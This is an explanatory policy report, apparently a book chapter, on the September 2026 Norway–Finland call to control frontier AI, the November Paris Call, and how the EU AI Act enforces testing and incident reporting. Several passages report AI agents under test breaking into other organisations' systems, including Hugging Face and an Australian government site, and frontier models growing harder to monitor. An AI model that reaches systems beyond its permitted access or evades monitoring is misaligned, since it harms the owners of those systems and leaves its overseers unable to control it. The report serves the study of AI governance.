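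## Why did leaders outside the United States and China issue their own calls in 2026?

Exactly seven months after India published the New Delhi declaration, the leaders of Norway and Finland released a statement of about 250 words on the dangers of frontier models. In November, France released a longer statement, which both governments and AI companies signed. Both statements were open calls, and neither the United States nor China signed either at launch.

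### The months before the calls

Heads of government and of AI companies discussed AI on 17 June at the G7 summit in Evian, France. The November meeting in Paris continued those talks, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). Over the summer, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that AI systems under test had broken into other organisations' computers.

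In September, people in the AI industry began to warn the public about their own products. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* reports that on September 8 the former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon said AI could kill the human race by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who works on safety at Anthropic, put the chance of that above 10%. Within days, Anthropic head Dario Amodei, OpenAI head Sam Altman, and Elon Musk had all called for slower development.

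Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, thought governments would never accept such statements from another industry. If the heads of three arms companies had said they were losing control of what they made, he told a Norwegian news agency, "we would have stepped in." Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026) carried the interview on 16 September, and by then he was in touch with colleagues abroad. When he and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched their initiative five days later, he described it as a response to the companies' concerns, according to News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026).

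*The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026), a Wall Street Journal report, describes how informally the group came together. Støre texted Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, who agreed within ten minutes, by Støre's account. Around the same time, Carney was discussing AI regulation with President Macron on Saint-Pierre and Miquelon, the French islands off Newfoundland. Leaders and their aides told the Journal that they saw the United States as reluctant to address the risks of a technology that was driving its share prices and economic growth.

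Støre's comparison with arms makers has a weakness, because an AI company may gain from sounding the alarm. The Brussels Times opinion piece *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* points out that a slowdown binding on China would freeze the race while American companies still led it. Amodei had paired his proposal with tighter export controls. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia resisted the idea, and Norwegian AI researchers disagreed among themselves about the risks. But the break-ins had happened whatever anyone's motives, and Støre and Stubb mention them before the warnings. They also leave out the slowdown that Amodei and Altman had proposed.

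The United States and China were meanwhile making their own arrangements. On 19 September President Trump vowed not to allow the "destruction" of the AI industry, and a day later American and Chinese officials discussed a channel for raising concerns about AI, according to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026). When Trump hosted Xi Jinping that week, they agreed on a hotline for high-risk incidents. No other country is party to it, though such incidents can harm other countries. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, revealed on 23 September that an OpenAI agent had got into an Australian government website in June. A government in that position has no vote on the rules the developer follows at home and no place on the hotline, so it has good reason to want a forum that includes it. This seems to explain who joined the call better than the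 developers' warnings do, because Washington and Beijing had heard those warnings too.

### What the September call asks for

*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) opens with AI's benefits and moves quickly to its risks. The leaders write that AI must stay under human direction, oversight and control, and that developers and users must respect international law. They then make three requests, one each to companies, governments and members of the United Nations.

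The leaders ask companies to develop transparent safety protocols, "including mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation". "Mandatory" is an odd word in a request to companies, because a company can require a test in its own procedures and later change them unless a law prevents it. The leaders may well have had laws in mind (The Jakarta Post reported that they wanted binding measures), but a developer could meet the literal request with its own internal rule.

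The leaders are firmer in demanding outside scrutiny. They say qualified evaluators should have enough access to assess the risks, but they don't specify how much access is enough or who decides that an evaluator is qualified. An evaluator who can only send questions to a finished model, as any customer can, will miss things that one with access to the model's internals or to a version without safeguards might find.

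The call asks governments and regional organisations, such as the EU and the African Union, to coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and ensure that countries in every region have access to scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation. This access gives governments with no evaluators of their own a reason to sign. The passage on incidents does not specify which failures count as serious, who has to report them, to whom, or how soon.

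The leaders are asking UN members for less than the headlines suggest. Støre compared his proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which oversees nuclear safety and non-proliferation. But the leaders ask states only to "explore creating" a body that could set standards, "enable" verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. The text contains no provision that would let this body inspect a laboratory or order a developer to stop.

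The leaders' call includes no pause, no deadline and no date for a further meeting. It refers to capability thresholds without naming one, although ministers in Seoul had hoped to have proposals on thresholds ready by early 2025. It also does not define a frontier model. As Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out, the call is not binding, and governments would still have to negotiate all the details.

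The leaders also make no promises about their own countries' laws. Two of the requests apply partly to them, as governments and UN members, but only as part of a larger group. The German chancellor, for example, does not say that Germany will pass a testing law.

Unlike the 2025 Paris summit statement, the September call is not limited to civil uses of AI. The leaders don't mention military models, so it is unclear whether they meant to include them.

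### Who signed, and who was missing

Twenty-two people signed at the launch, representing twenty countries and the European Commission, though some reports counted twenty-one countries. Ursula von der Leyen signed for the Commission, and Finland's president and prime minister both signed. Eight of the countries are EU members: Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Ireland, Latvia, the Netherlands and Spain. The others are Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Iceland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Moldova, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the UAE. Foreign ministers signed for Bahrain, Türkiye and the UAE.

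The signatories are more varied than the Journal's phrase "Western leaders" implies. South Africa and Türkiye had not endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which required almost nothing of them, yet both signed a text about loss of control. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said he signed because the risks cross borders and safeguards therefore need international cooperation.

The United States, China, India, Brazil, Japan, South Korea, France and the United Kingdom were all absent from the launch. The Journal placed Macron among the leaders behind the wider push for controls, but his name is not on the launch list. Three days later, ChannelNews' *Plus de 20 pays signent une déclaration appelant à une régulation mondiale* (2026) reported that France had not yet signed, and speculated that some absentees would rather launch a text than add their names to someone else's. Britain's prime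 minister, Andy Burnham, had his own plan for an agreement under the British presidency of the G20 in 2027. The others may have disagreed with the text, but a late invitation or a slow foreign ministry could equally explain their absence.

The missing signatories matter more than the number of signatures. Canada is the only signatory that Stanford's survey credited with a notable AI model in 2025. Five of the ten founders of the international network of AI safety institutes signed (Australia, Canada, the EU, Kenya and Singapore), but the United Kingdom, whose institute is among the most experienced, did not. The twenty signatory countries make up about a tenth of the UN's membership, well short of the third that Finnemore and Sikkink give as a rough tipping point for a new norm to spread.

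UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the call on the day it came out. WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026) reports that he repeated the call's proposal for an institution almost word for word. The UN's independent scientific panel on AI published a brief on loss of human control the same day.

### The American and Chinese positions at the Security Council

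France held the presidency of the UN Security Council that month and used it to convene a meeting on AI and international security on 23 September. None of the five countries that can veto the Council's resolutions (the United States, China, Russia, France and the United Kingdom) had signed the call.

Four guests spoke first. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel, warned of catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control. He asked for a common definition of an AI incident and a shared way to report one, which would fill a gap in the September text. Altman wanted international standards for measuring what models can do, and secure channels for warning governments about new threats, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Amodei suggested starting with narrow agreements that every state could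 accept, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted a way for states to check on one another.

The fourth guest, Clément Delangue, runs Hugging Face, one of the hacked companies. He told the Council that the company had defended itself with a Chinese model because comparable American models restricted such work. This complicates the case for strict safeguards, since restrictions that hinder attackers can also hinder the companies they attack.

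Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, replied for the United States. He accepted international dialogue but said that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) reports. He argued that, for the sake of accountability, American representatives should regulate for Americans and other governments for their own people. He also said that "you cannot govern technology you do not understand", as quoted in The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*, and he wanted the Council to spread good practice so that states could build expertise at home.

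He also argued that Washington was already acting, so on this view rapid progress was no reason to pause. According to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*, he told the Council that the government had worked with frontier developers on testing new abilities, set up clearinghouses to coordinate the repair of software flaws, and clarified which existing law-enforcement powers cover harmful uses.

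The argument about accountability is serious, because Støre and Stubb answer to Norwegian and Finnish voters, and no American has voted for the rules they would like OpenAI to follow. Australians have not voted for the rules OpenAI follows now either, yet its agent got into an Australian government website. A national law can keep a model off the national market, but it does much less about a model that reaches the country's computers from abroad. Asked about working more closely with China, Trump gave reporters a reason unrelated to accountability: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."

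China's ambassador, Fu Cong, told the same meeting that the UN had an important role. He wanted a "consensus-based global governance framework at an early date" that gave equal weight to development and security, and stronger arrangements for emergencies and cross-border cooperation. He also criticised "exclusive small circles" in technology, a reference to Pax Silica, the American-led effort to make Western supply chains for AI and chips less dependent on China.

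Fu's position is much closer to the September call than Kratsios's, and The Irish Times notes that Beijing does not oppose international oversight within the UN. Yet China did not sign, and the phrase "consensus-based" may help explain why. China could refuse any rule it disliked in a framework that works by consensus, whereas Støre and Stubb offered a finished text. Beijing had also founded its own intergovernmental body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, in July. And its foreign ministry had dismissed Amodei's slowdown as fearmongering, which is understandable given the export controls that came with it.

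Russia sided with neither the United States nor China. Its deputy ambassador, Alexander Repkin, agreed that humans must keep control of AI, but he wanted each state to decide how, and any dialogue to be limited to governments and run by consensus, according to Xinhua's *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026). Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said that protecting the public could not be left to technology companies, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). The UN meeting ended without an agreement or a common limit on the pace of development, according to RMF24's *Bez porozumienia ws. AI na szczycie ONZ*.

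The United States could have vetoed any resolution creating a regulator, so none could have passed. But France got the heads of two frontier developers to call for international standards in front of the government that most opposed a global body to set them. Seven weeks later, France invited them to sign a document.

### The Paris Call's three commitments

Macron brought together about fifty people on 9 November, in Paris and by video. Leaders from eight countries besides France took part, along with Altman, Amodei and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, joined but did not sign the resulting Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Dutch government published the full text as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026).

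Governments, researchers and developers first commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. The framework would cover help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, as well as loss of control. They agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to collect them in a public repository. Different developers' test results are often hard to compare today. A standard format would make this easier, and the repository would at least let countries without an evaluation body read what others had found. How useful this would be depends on what counts as sensitive, which the signatories leave open.

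The commitment on responsibility is the longest and most uneven. All signatories promise strict compliance with safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities", so they have nothing to comply with where no such standard exists. The wording also leaves the rules to individual states, much as Kratsios had recommended to the Security Council. Governments "recognize the need" for laws that settle who is liable for large-scale damage, including cross-border damage, but don't promise to pass any.

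Developers commit to disclosing their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They also commit to supporting independent evaluation, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with "existing practices and arrangements". A developer that already lets outsiders test its models on its own terms could meet this commitment without changing its practices.

Developers go further on shutdown, promising to build mechanisms that can stop a model's operations, including during training and internal use. The September call had focused on testing before release, but the systems that broke into other companies' computers over the summer were still being tested, so a rule about release would not have covered them. In this passage, "pauses" means interrupting a particular model, not pausing AI development.

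The last commitment is to share information and give early warning, but most of the details are tentative. The signatories "recognize the value" of a common way to classify incidents and of sharing timely information about serious ones, and they will explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help". The one definite promise is that governments will give whistleblowers confidential channels to raise concerns without fear of retaliation. That could matter a good deal, since several of September's warnings came from people who worked, or had worked, at a frontier developer.

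The official copies of the Paris call list different signatories. The Canadian Prime Minister's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The Dutch page adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Leaders from those three countries were at the meeting, and the Dutch list matches the attendance list exactly, so a Dutch official may have mistaken participants for signatories. *KI-Risiken*, from the German news agency dpa-AFX, also lists the six and names the other three only as participants. Six is the safer figure, though the call was open and more governments could join.

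The copies differ in substance too. The Dutch version and the host's version, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), include verification among the areas that need urgent results, but the Canadian version does not. Ottawa may have posted an earlier draft. Either way, the commitments that follow don't set up any verification.

### When companies sign beside governments

The Canadian list of signatories has ten companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. The Dutch list omits Sakana AI. Four civil society organisations also signed, including LawZero, which Bengio founded. The French presidency described the declaration as the first to bring together commitments from AI companies for a coordinated international response, but the Bletchley statement on safety testing and the companies' own commitments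 in Seoul six months later were precedents.

In their September call, Støre and Stubb asked developers to test their models, but no developer had agreed to anything. OpenAI and Anthropic filled that gap in Paris by signing promises about their own models, although the US government stayed out. In the invented example of the four drafting states, the host had to choose between weakening the testing clause and losing Alder. Macron found a third option, which was to get commitments from the companies without their government.

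The developers' participation probably weakened the language on outside testing. In September the leaders wanted evaluators to have "sufficient access to assess risks". In November, with the developers as signatories, the duty was to "support" evaluation where appropriate and in line with existing practice. Nothing public shows who asked for the qualifications, but they protect the developers, and a company that has to sign a text can refuse until the wording suits it. It is also awkward for a government to endorse a joint list of good practices with firms that it may later have to fine.

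The promises on shutdown and disclosure matter most for OpenAI and Anthropic. Of the other companies that signed, Synthesia makes video avatars, Black Forest Labs makes image generators, and Mistral and Cohere were still below the frontier threshold in July. Google and Meta did not sign, and neither did any Chinese company, so a developer that did sign might reasonably wonder why it should accept duties that its competitors avoid.

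CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, objected that the declaration lacks enforcement power. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports this criticism and notes that the text contains no shared risk limits. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) finds no timetable or sanctions in the French announcement, and BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* describes enforcement of the commitments as unclear.

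Macron presented the result more favourably, saying in a message quoted in NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures* (2026) that he had secured commitments from everyone on independent assessment, the sharing of alerts and the responsibility of developers. Those commitments don't answer CeSIA's objection, because none of them sets a level of danger at which a developer must not train or release a model. Under the Paris text, a company could find that its model gives real help with a biological weapon, disclose this, keep a working off switch and still release the model, unless a national authority had forbidden it.

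The better defence of the Paris Call is that it prepares for a limit. A limit needs measurements people trust, and common evaluation methods and published results would help provide them. But the signatories didn't set a date by which someone would use this preparatory work, and it needs one.

### What the open calls gained and lost

| | Call for Control, 21 September | Paris Call, 9 November |
|---|---|---|
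| Launched by | Norway and Finland | France |
| First signatories | 22 leaders, from 20 countries and the European Commission | Six countries, ten companies and four civil society organisations |
| US and Chinese governments | Did not sign | Did not sign |
| Frontier developers | None | OpenAI and Anthropic, but not Google or Meta |
| Testing | Mandatory before release, with independent evaluation | Common framework; independent evaluation "where appropriate"; some results published |
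| Incidents | Shared reporting | Common classification and timely sharing; possibly a new mechanism |
| Shutdown | Not mentioned | Developers must be able to stop a model, including in training and internal use |
| Liability and whistleblowers | Not mentioned | Need for clearer liability recognised; confidential channels promised |
| Capability thresholds | Mentioned, none named | Not mentioned |
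| New institution | UN members to explore one | None; relies on existing networks |
| Deadline or penalty | None | None |

The most obvious gain was speed. Støre was still phoning colleagues on 16 September, and the call came out on the 21st. Before the 2025 Paris summit, the European Commission alone had spent more than two months getting its negotiating mandate and showing drafts to member states. A slower text would have come too late to influence what world leaders discussed during their week in New York.

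The method also let a small group write about severe risk without needing a reluctant government's permission. The word "risks" appears five times in the September call but never in the much longer New Delhi declaration. The call could also gain wider support before the next summit. In his General Assembly speech that same week, Singapore's foreign minister suggested a UN framework convention on AI safeguards. The Paris signatories cited the September call among the efforts that theirs built on.

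Issuing a call without negotiating the text also had drawbacks. Leaders who disliked it could ignore it, and the governments with the most influence over frontier developers did. Leaders who were unsure could not negotiate changes. India or Brazil might have wanted more on access to technology in exchange for a signature, but governments can only sign an open call or decline. Consensus talks are slow and weaken the wording, but they oblige governments to state their objections.

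Open calls are also easy to launch, so leaders launch several. By November, attention was split among the September call, the Paris Call, Burnham's G20 plan, Singapore's convention and a "technology stability" body proposed by Carney. These initiatives overlap a good deal, but the same small group of governments has to staff and promote most of them.

Of the six countries that signed the Paris call, only France had not already signed the September one. Fifteen of the September countries, including Germany, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa, were not among the first signatories in Paris. dpa-AFX noted that no EU officials were on the list of participants, although von der Leyen had signed in September. France gained the support of two frontier developers, but its coalition of states was less than a third the size of the one Norway and Finland had assembled seven weeks earlier.

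## What does EU law add to international AI safety norms?

When the leaders of Norway and Finland called for mandatory testing in September 2026, the European Union had already required it for a year. Under the AI Act, any developer that sells one of the largest general-purpose AI models in Europe has to test it, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. These rules took effect on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

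The EU AI Act settles several points that the open calls left vague, such as who must report an incident and what penalties a developer risks by not reporting one. But it covers only developers that want European customers, and lawyers disagree about whether it applies to a model that causes damage before it goes on sale.

### Which models the Act covers

The AI Act places four duties on providers of general-purpose models, according to *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law from the firm Osborne Clarke. A provider must keep technical documentation, including test results, ready for the authorities. It must tell companies that build on the model what the model can and cannot do. It must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers that release a model openly are exempt from the first two duties,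 unless the model carries systemic risk.

Providers of models with systemic risk have four further duties. They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave). They must also assess and reduce risks on a European scale, report serious incidents "without undue delay", and protect the model and its hardware against cyberattack.

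A model carries systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities". These are hard to measure, so the law presumes them once training has used more than 10^25 operations, according to the European Commission's *Article 51*. The Commission can also designate a model below this threshold as carrying systemic risk, and it must update the threshold when technical progress makes it obsolete.

A common estimate of training computation multiplies six by the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and by the number of tokens (the fragments of text it learns from). Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, that gives:

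6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations

This is 3.6 times the EU threshold but about a third of the Californian one. A model trained on the same 15 trillion tokens would cross the EU threshold at about 111 billion parameters.

Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only the active ones count in the formula. If the 400-billion-parameter model used 40 billion at a time, the total would fall to 3.6 × 10^24 and the presumption would not apply. But the Act counts cumulative computation, so later training can take a model over the threshold.

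### A developer in Seoul enters the European market

Suppose a company in Seoul plans to train the larger model, with all 400 billion parameters active, and sell access to it in Europe. The law firm Steptoe explains that the Act applies to providers wherever they are established, so the company has the same duties as a competitor in Paris.

The first deadline may come long before the model is finished. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will, and it can do the calculation above as soon as it has planned the training run. The developer may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but the Commission can reject the argument. If the developer doesn't notify the Commission, the Commission can still designate the model as posing systemic risk once it finds out. None of the four summit texts gives governments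 this kind of advance notice.

Before launch, the company must appoint an authorised representative in the EU. The representative checks that the documentation exists, keeps a copy for ten years after launch, and answers questions from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. A representative who has reason to think the company is breaking the rules must resign and tell the AI Office why.

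The company then evaluates the model and launches it, without needing a licence or the AI Office's approval. The AI Office can demand the evaluation results and act on them. The Act itself does not require an outside evaluator, so the September call went further by asking for independent evaluation before release.

### What the Code of Practice adds, and who signed it

Companies cannot tell exactly what the EU's AI Act requires from phrases such as "state of the art" and "without undue delay". The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the EU published on 10 July 2025, gives more specific instructions. Independent experts wrote it after consulting companies, researchers and campaigners. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter is only for providers of models with systemic risk.

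A company that signs the Code's safety chapter writes a general framework for managing risk and a report on each model, and submits both to the AI Office. It must always consider four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; offensive hacking; and harmful manipulation. For each danger, it defines levels of risk and decides which level is unacceptable. Ministers in Seoul had hoped governments would agree on such thresholds. Under the Code, developers set their own, which the AI Office can question.

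The safety chapter also asks for independent outside evaluators, with exceptions for models similar to ones already shown to be safe and for companies that cannot find anyone qualified. Its deadlines for a first incident report depend on the harm:

- two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model
- ten days for a death
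- fifteen days for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment

The Commission's list of signatories includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, complaining of legal uncertainty and measures that went beyond the Act. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. No Chinese developer was on the first list, published that August.

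A company that refuses to sign the Code is still bound by the Act. Meta, which refused, has the same legal duties as Google but must show the Commission by other means that it meets them. The Code therefore differs from a summit declaration, which is also voluntary, because a company that declines to sign the Code must still answer to a regulator.

### What the AI Office has done since August 2026

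Until the summer of 2026 the Commission depended on AI companies' goodwill for access to their models. In May, OpenAI offered it access to a new model, GPT-5.5 Cyber. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that four or five meetings with Anthropic had not produced access to Claude Mythos Preview, the model that had caused alarm about AI hacking that spring. Britain's AI Security Institute had already tested Mythos, although it had no comparable law behind it. The EU's law evidently did not guarantee access, at least while nobody could enforce it.

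Since 2 August the AI Office has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations, order corrective steps and impose fines, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports. The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the market. The maximum fine for a model provider is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If the company in Seoul had a worldwide turnover of €2 billion, it could be fined up to €60 million.

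The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. One went to developers of advanced models and covered security, external evaluation and monitoring after release. The other went to more than thirty companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reports that the recipients were in the United States, Europe and Asia, and Arab48 adds that some were Chinese.

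Companies have to answer the AI Office's requests for information and can be fined for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, according to the European Commission's *Article 91*. Andreas Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, had found the supervisors very cooperative before August. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, he warns that the first document, titled "Simple request for information", was less simple than its title suggests.

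In October, Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, disclosed that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients of the AI Office's information requests. The requests concerned break-ins that summer, when an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face and an Anthropic model got into the systems of three other organisations. Both companies had told the Commission about the break-ins before they told the public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. But the AI Office found the documents they volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which cites a Euronews report.

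By late November the Commission had sent both companies further questions about how many incidents had occurred, where the EU was affected and what the companies had changed since. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

These are still the first steps of enforcement. In an open letter that Uuk describes, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell urged EU leaders to move on to evaluations, fines and, if necessary, removal from the market. They also called it a weakness that the law's most demanding duties rest on what developers declare about themselves. The Commission would need its own way to check claims about training computation or test results. It is building secure test environments to examine advanced models itself,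 according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

The September call may already have slightly influenced how the Commission presents its enforcement. When Virkkunen announced the requests in Dublin, she said that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control", which closely follows the wording of the call that the Commission's president had signed three weeks earlier. The legal duties behind the requests predate the call, so any influence was more on the Commission's language than on its powers.

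### Does the Act cover a model that escapes during testing?

Virkkunen also said in October that the EU had enough tools to deal with AI systems that slip out of control. She argued that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle, according to Arab48. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute that reading in the case of the summer's incidents.

IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the Act excludes models that developers use only for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. A developer could argue that an agent that breaks out of a test is still a research model, regardless of how much damage it does. On that reading, the AI Office would have no case until the developer placed the model on the market.

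The Commission can reply that the Act requires providers to reduce systemic risks arising from a model's "development" as well as from its sale and use. Providers must also notify the Commission as soon as they know that a model will cross the threshold, which may be months before release. These provisions would make little sense if the Act did not apply to models before release.

The Commission's argument seems strong when a company is testing a model it already sells or is about to sell in Europe. It is much weaker for a model the company keeps for internal use. No court has ruled on the question, and Virkkunen is more confident about it than the law justifies.

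Even with a favourable ruling, the Commission could not switch off a model in an American laboratory, but a fine based on worldwide turnover might lead the developer to run safer tests.

### How a European rule might spread

EU law can influence conduct elsewhere in two ways, which lawyers call the Brussels effect. A company may find it cheaper to follow the European rule everywhere than to run two versions of its business, or other legislatures may copy the rule. Virkkunen told Finnish television in August that international players take EU rules into account and that Europe is in this way "helping to set the standards for AI" (Cakirtekin, 2026, *EU technology chief warns of AI losing human control*).

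The usual precedent is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. Companies rebuilt their systems for collecting and storing personal data to comply with it, and had little reason to keep weaker ones for other countries. Schwab and colleagues discuss an argument by a researcher named Christoph that AI is different because companies can more easily limit their compliance to one market. A developer can sell the same model everywhere but give European customers the full documentation and others the minimum. The second set of documents costs little, since most of the expense is in building the model.

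They also cite another researcher, Iradukunda, who counters that signatories are likely to treat the Code of Practice as a global baseline, because its safety measures apply to the model itself and customising a model for each market is expensive.

Each argument holds for different duties. If the company in Seoul trains its model to refuse requests for help with a biological weapon, users in Jakarta get the same model and the same protection. If the company writes a risk report for Brussels, Indonesian officials may never see it. Better security against theft helps everyone, while an incident report to the AI Office directly informs only the AI Office. Rules that change the model or how it is built are therefore the most likely to spread through companies. Much of the Act consists of rules that require companies to inform regulators, which are less likely to spread this way.

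It is also hard to tell how much of the companies' behaviour the EU has caused. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, more than a year before the Code appeared, several leading developers promised to publish safety frameworks. The Act also requires the AI Office to take "international approaches" into account when helping to draw up codes. So a common practice in 2026 might have begun as a voluntary promise and later become part of European regulation.

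The evidence that other legislatures copy EU law is mixed. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, regulates "high-impact" uses of AI much as the EU regulates high-risk ones. According to Schwab and colleagues, the term "general-purpose AI" also entered regulation through the EU AI Act. But the Act's binding duty to evaluate a model has not spread with the term to the other jurisdictions in their survey, and three-quarters of the survey's binding instruments don't define general-purpose AI. Definitions appear mostly in guidance and strategy papers, where they have the least legal effect.

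Most of these jurisdictions are extending older law. Four in five of the bodies responsible for general-purpose AI have mandates that predate the technology, and reporting duties use channels that governments built for other purposes. Prohibitions target uses of a system nearly four times as often as its capabilities. A regulator enforcing a ban on a use generally has to wait for misuse, whereas a ban on a dangerous capability would give it a reason to test the model beforehand.

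California is a useful comparison because it is home to several frontier developers. According to a study by Gomez and others, cited by Schwab and colleagues, California's law uses training computation to single out the largest models, as the EU's does, but relies on the categories "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incident", which have no direct European counterparts. The study also found that the reporting rules include no way to add up related incidents that are individually too small to report, no duty to report near misses, and no way to escalate a case because its harm would be irreversible. Schwab and colleagues found the same gaps across the middle powers.

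The survey is evidence that other legislatures have not adopted the EU's rules for frontier models, but its data end on 30 July 2026, three days before the Commission could enforce those rules. Governments that were waiting to see whether the Act works could not yet judge it. Policy analyst Anton Leicht doubts that they will be impressed. He argues that enforcement against frontier developers is politically fragile, and that earlier European technology laws spread abroad when they attracted little attention, whereas AI now attracts much more.

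### Did the digital omnibus weaken Europe's position?

The EU amended the Act shortly before much of it was due to apply. The Commission proposed a "digital omnibus" in November 2025, and the European Parliament and the member states adopted the part on AI in June 2026. That part came into force on 27 July, six days before the original deadline for most high-risk uses of AI, such as recruitment and policing.

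| Subject | Original Act | After the omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses | Rules apply from August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products | Rules apply from August 2027 | August 2028 |
| Systems that make non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material | No specific ban | Banned from December 2026, with exceptions for systems that have adequate safeguards |
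| Marking of AI-made content by systems already on sale | August 2026 | December 2026 |
| Staff training | Companies must ensure sufficient AI literacy | Companies must take measures to support it |
| AI in machinery | The Act and the machinery regulation both apply | Mainly the machinery regulation |
| AI products built on a company's own model | AI Office supervises if one provider made both | Also if two firms in the same group made them |
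| General-purpose models | Duties apply from August 2025 | Unchanged |

The omnibus also put the AI Office in charge of AI systems built into very large online platforms and search engines. It narrowed the definition of a safety component, so fewer products count as high-risk. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the changes, calls "the AI Act was delayed" a misleading summary, because the omnibus delayed some rules and added others.

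The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and the fact that many national authorities were not ready, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. Virkkunen denied that the Commission was "backing down". Critics had grounds for suspicion, however. TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027* reports that American and European technology companies had lobbied Brussels to relax the rules and that Washington had also raised concerns. France and Germany had also tried to soften the rules for AI models during negotiations on the original Act.

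For frontier models, the critics' case is weak. The omnibus kept the duties on evaluation, systemic risk and incidents, and gave the AI Office more to supervise. But Europe's credibility abroad depends on the whole Act. Countries without frontier developers can most easily copy the rules on high-risk uses, because those rules apply to local employers, hospitals and police forces. Legislators in Brazil or Kenya now have to wait until the end of 2027 to see how the rules work, and may reasonably wonder whether the EU will postpone them again.

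### Who speaks for the Union abroad

Only the Commission can enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models within the EU, but responsibility is less clearly divided abroad. Under the EU treaties, the Commission represents the Union on most matters and the High Representative does so on foreign and security policy, while member states remain responsible for their own national security. The Act excludes military and national-security uses, so a global agreement on frontier AI could easily involve all three.

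The Commission had to get the member states' approval before the Paris summit because EU law requires this approval even for non-binding texts. In 2016 the EU's Court of Justice annulled a Commission decision to sign a non-binding document with Switzerland because the Council, which represents the member states' governments, had not approved it first.

The September call came together within days, which left little time for that procedure. Von der Leyen signed it for the Commission, but her signature did not commit the nineteen member states whose own leaders had not signed.

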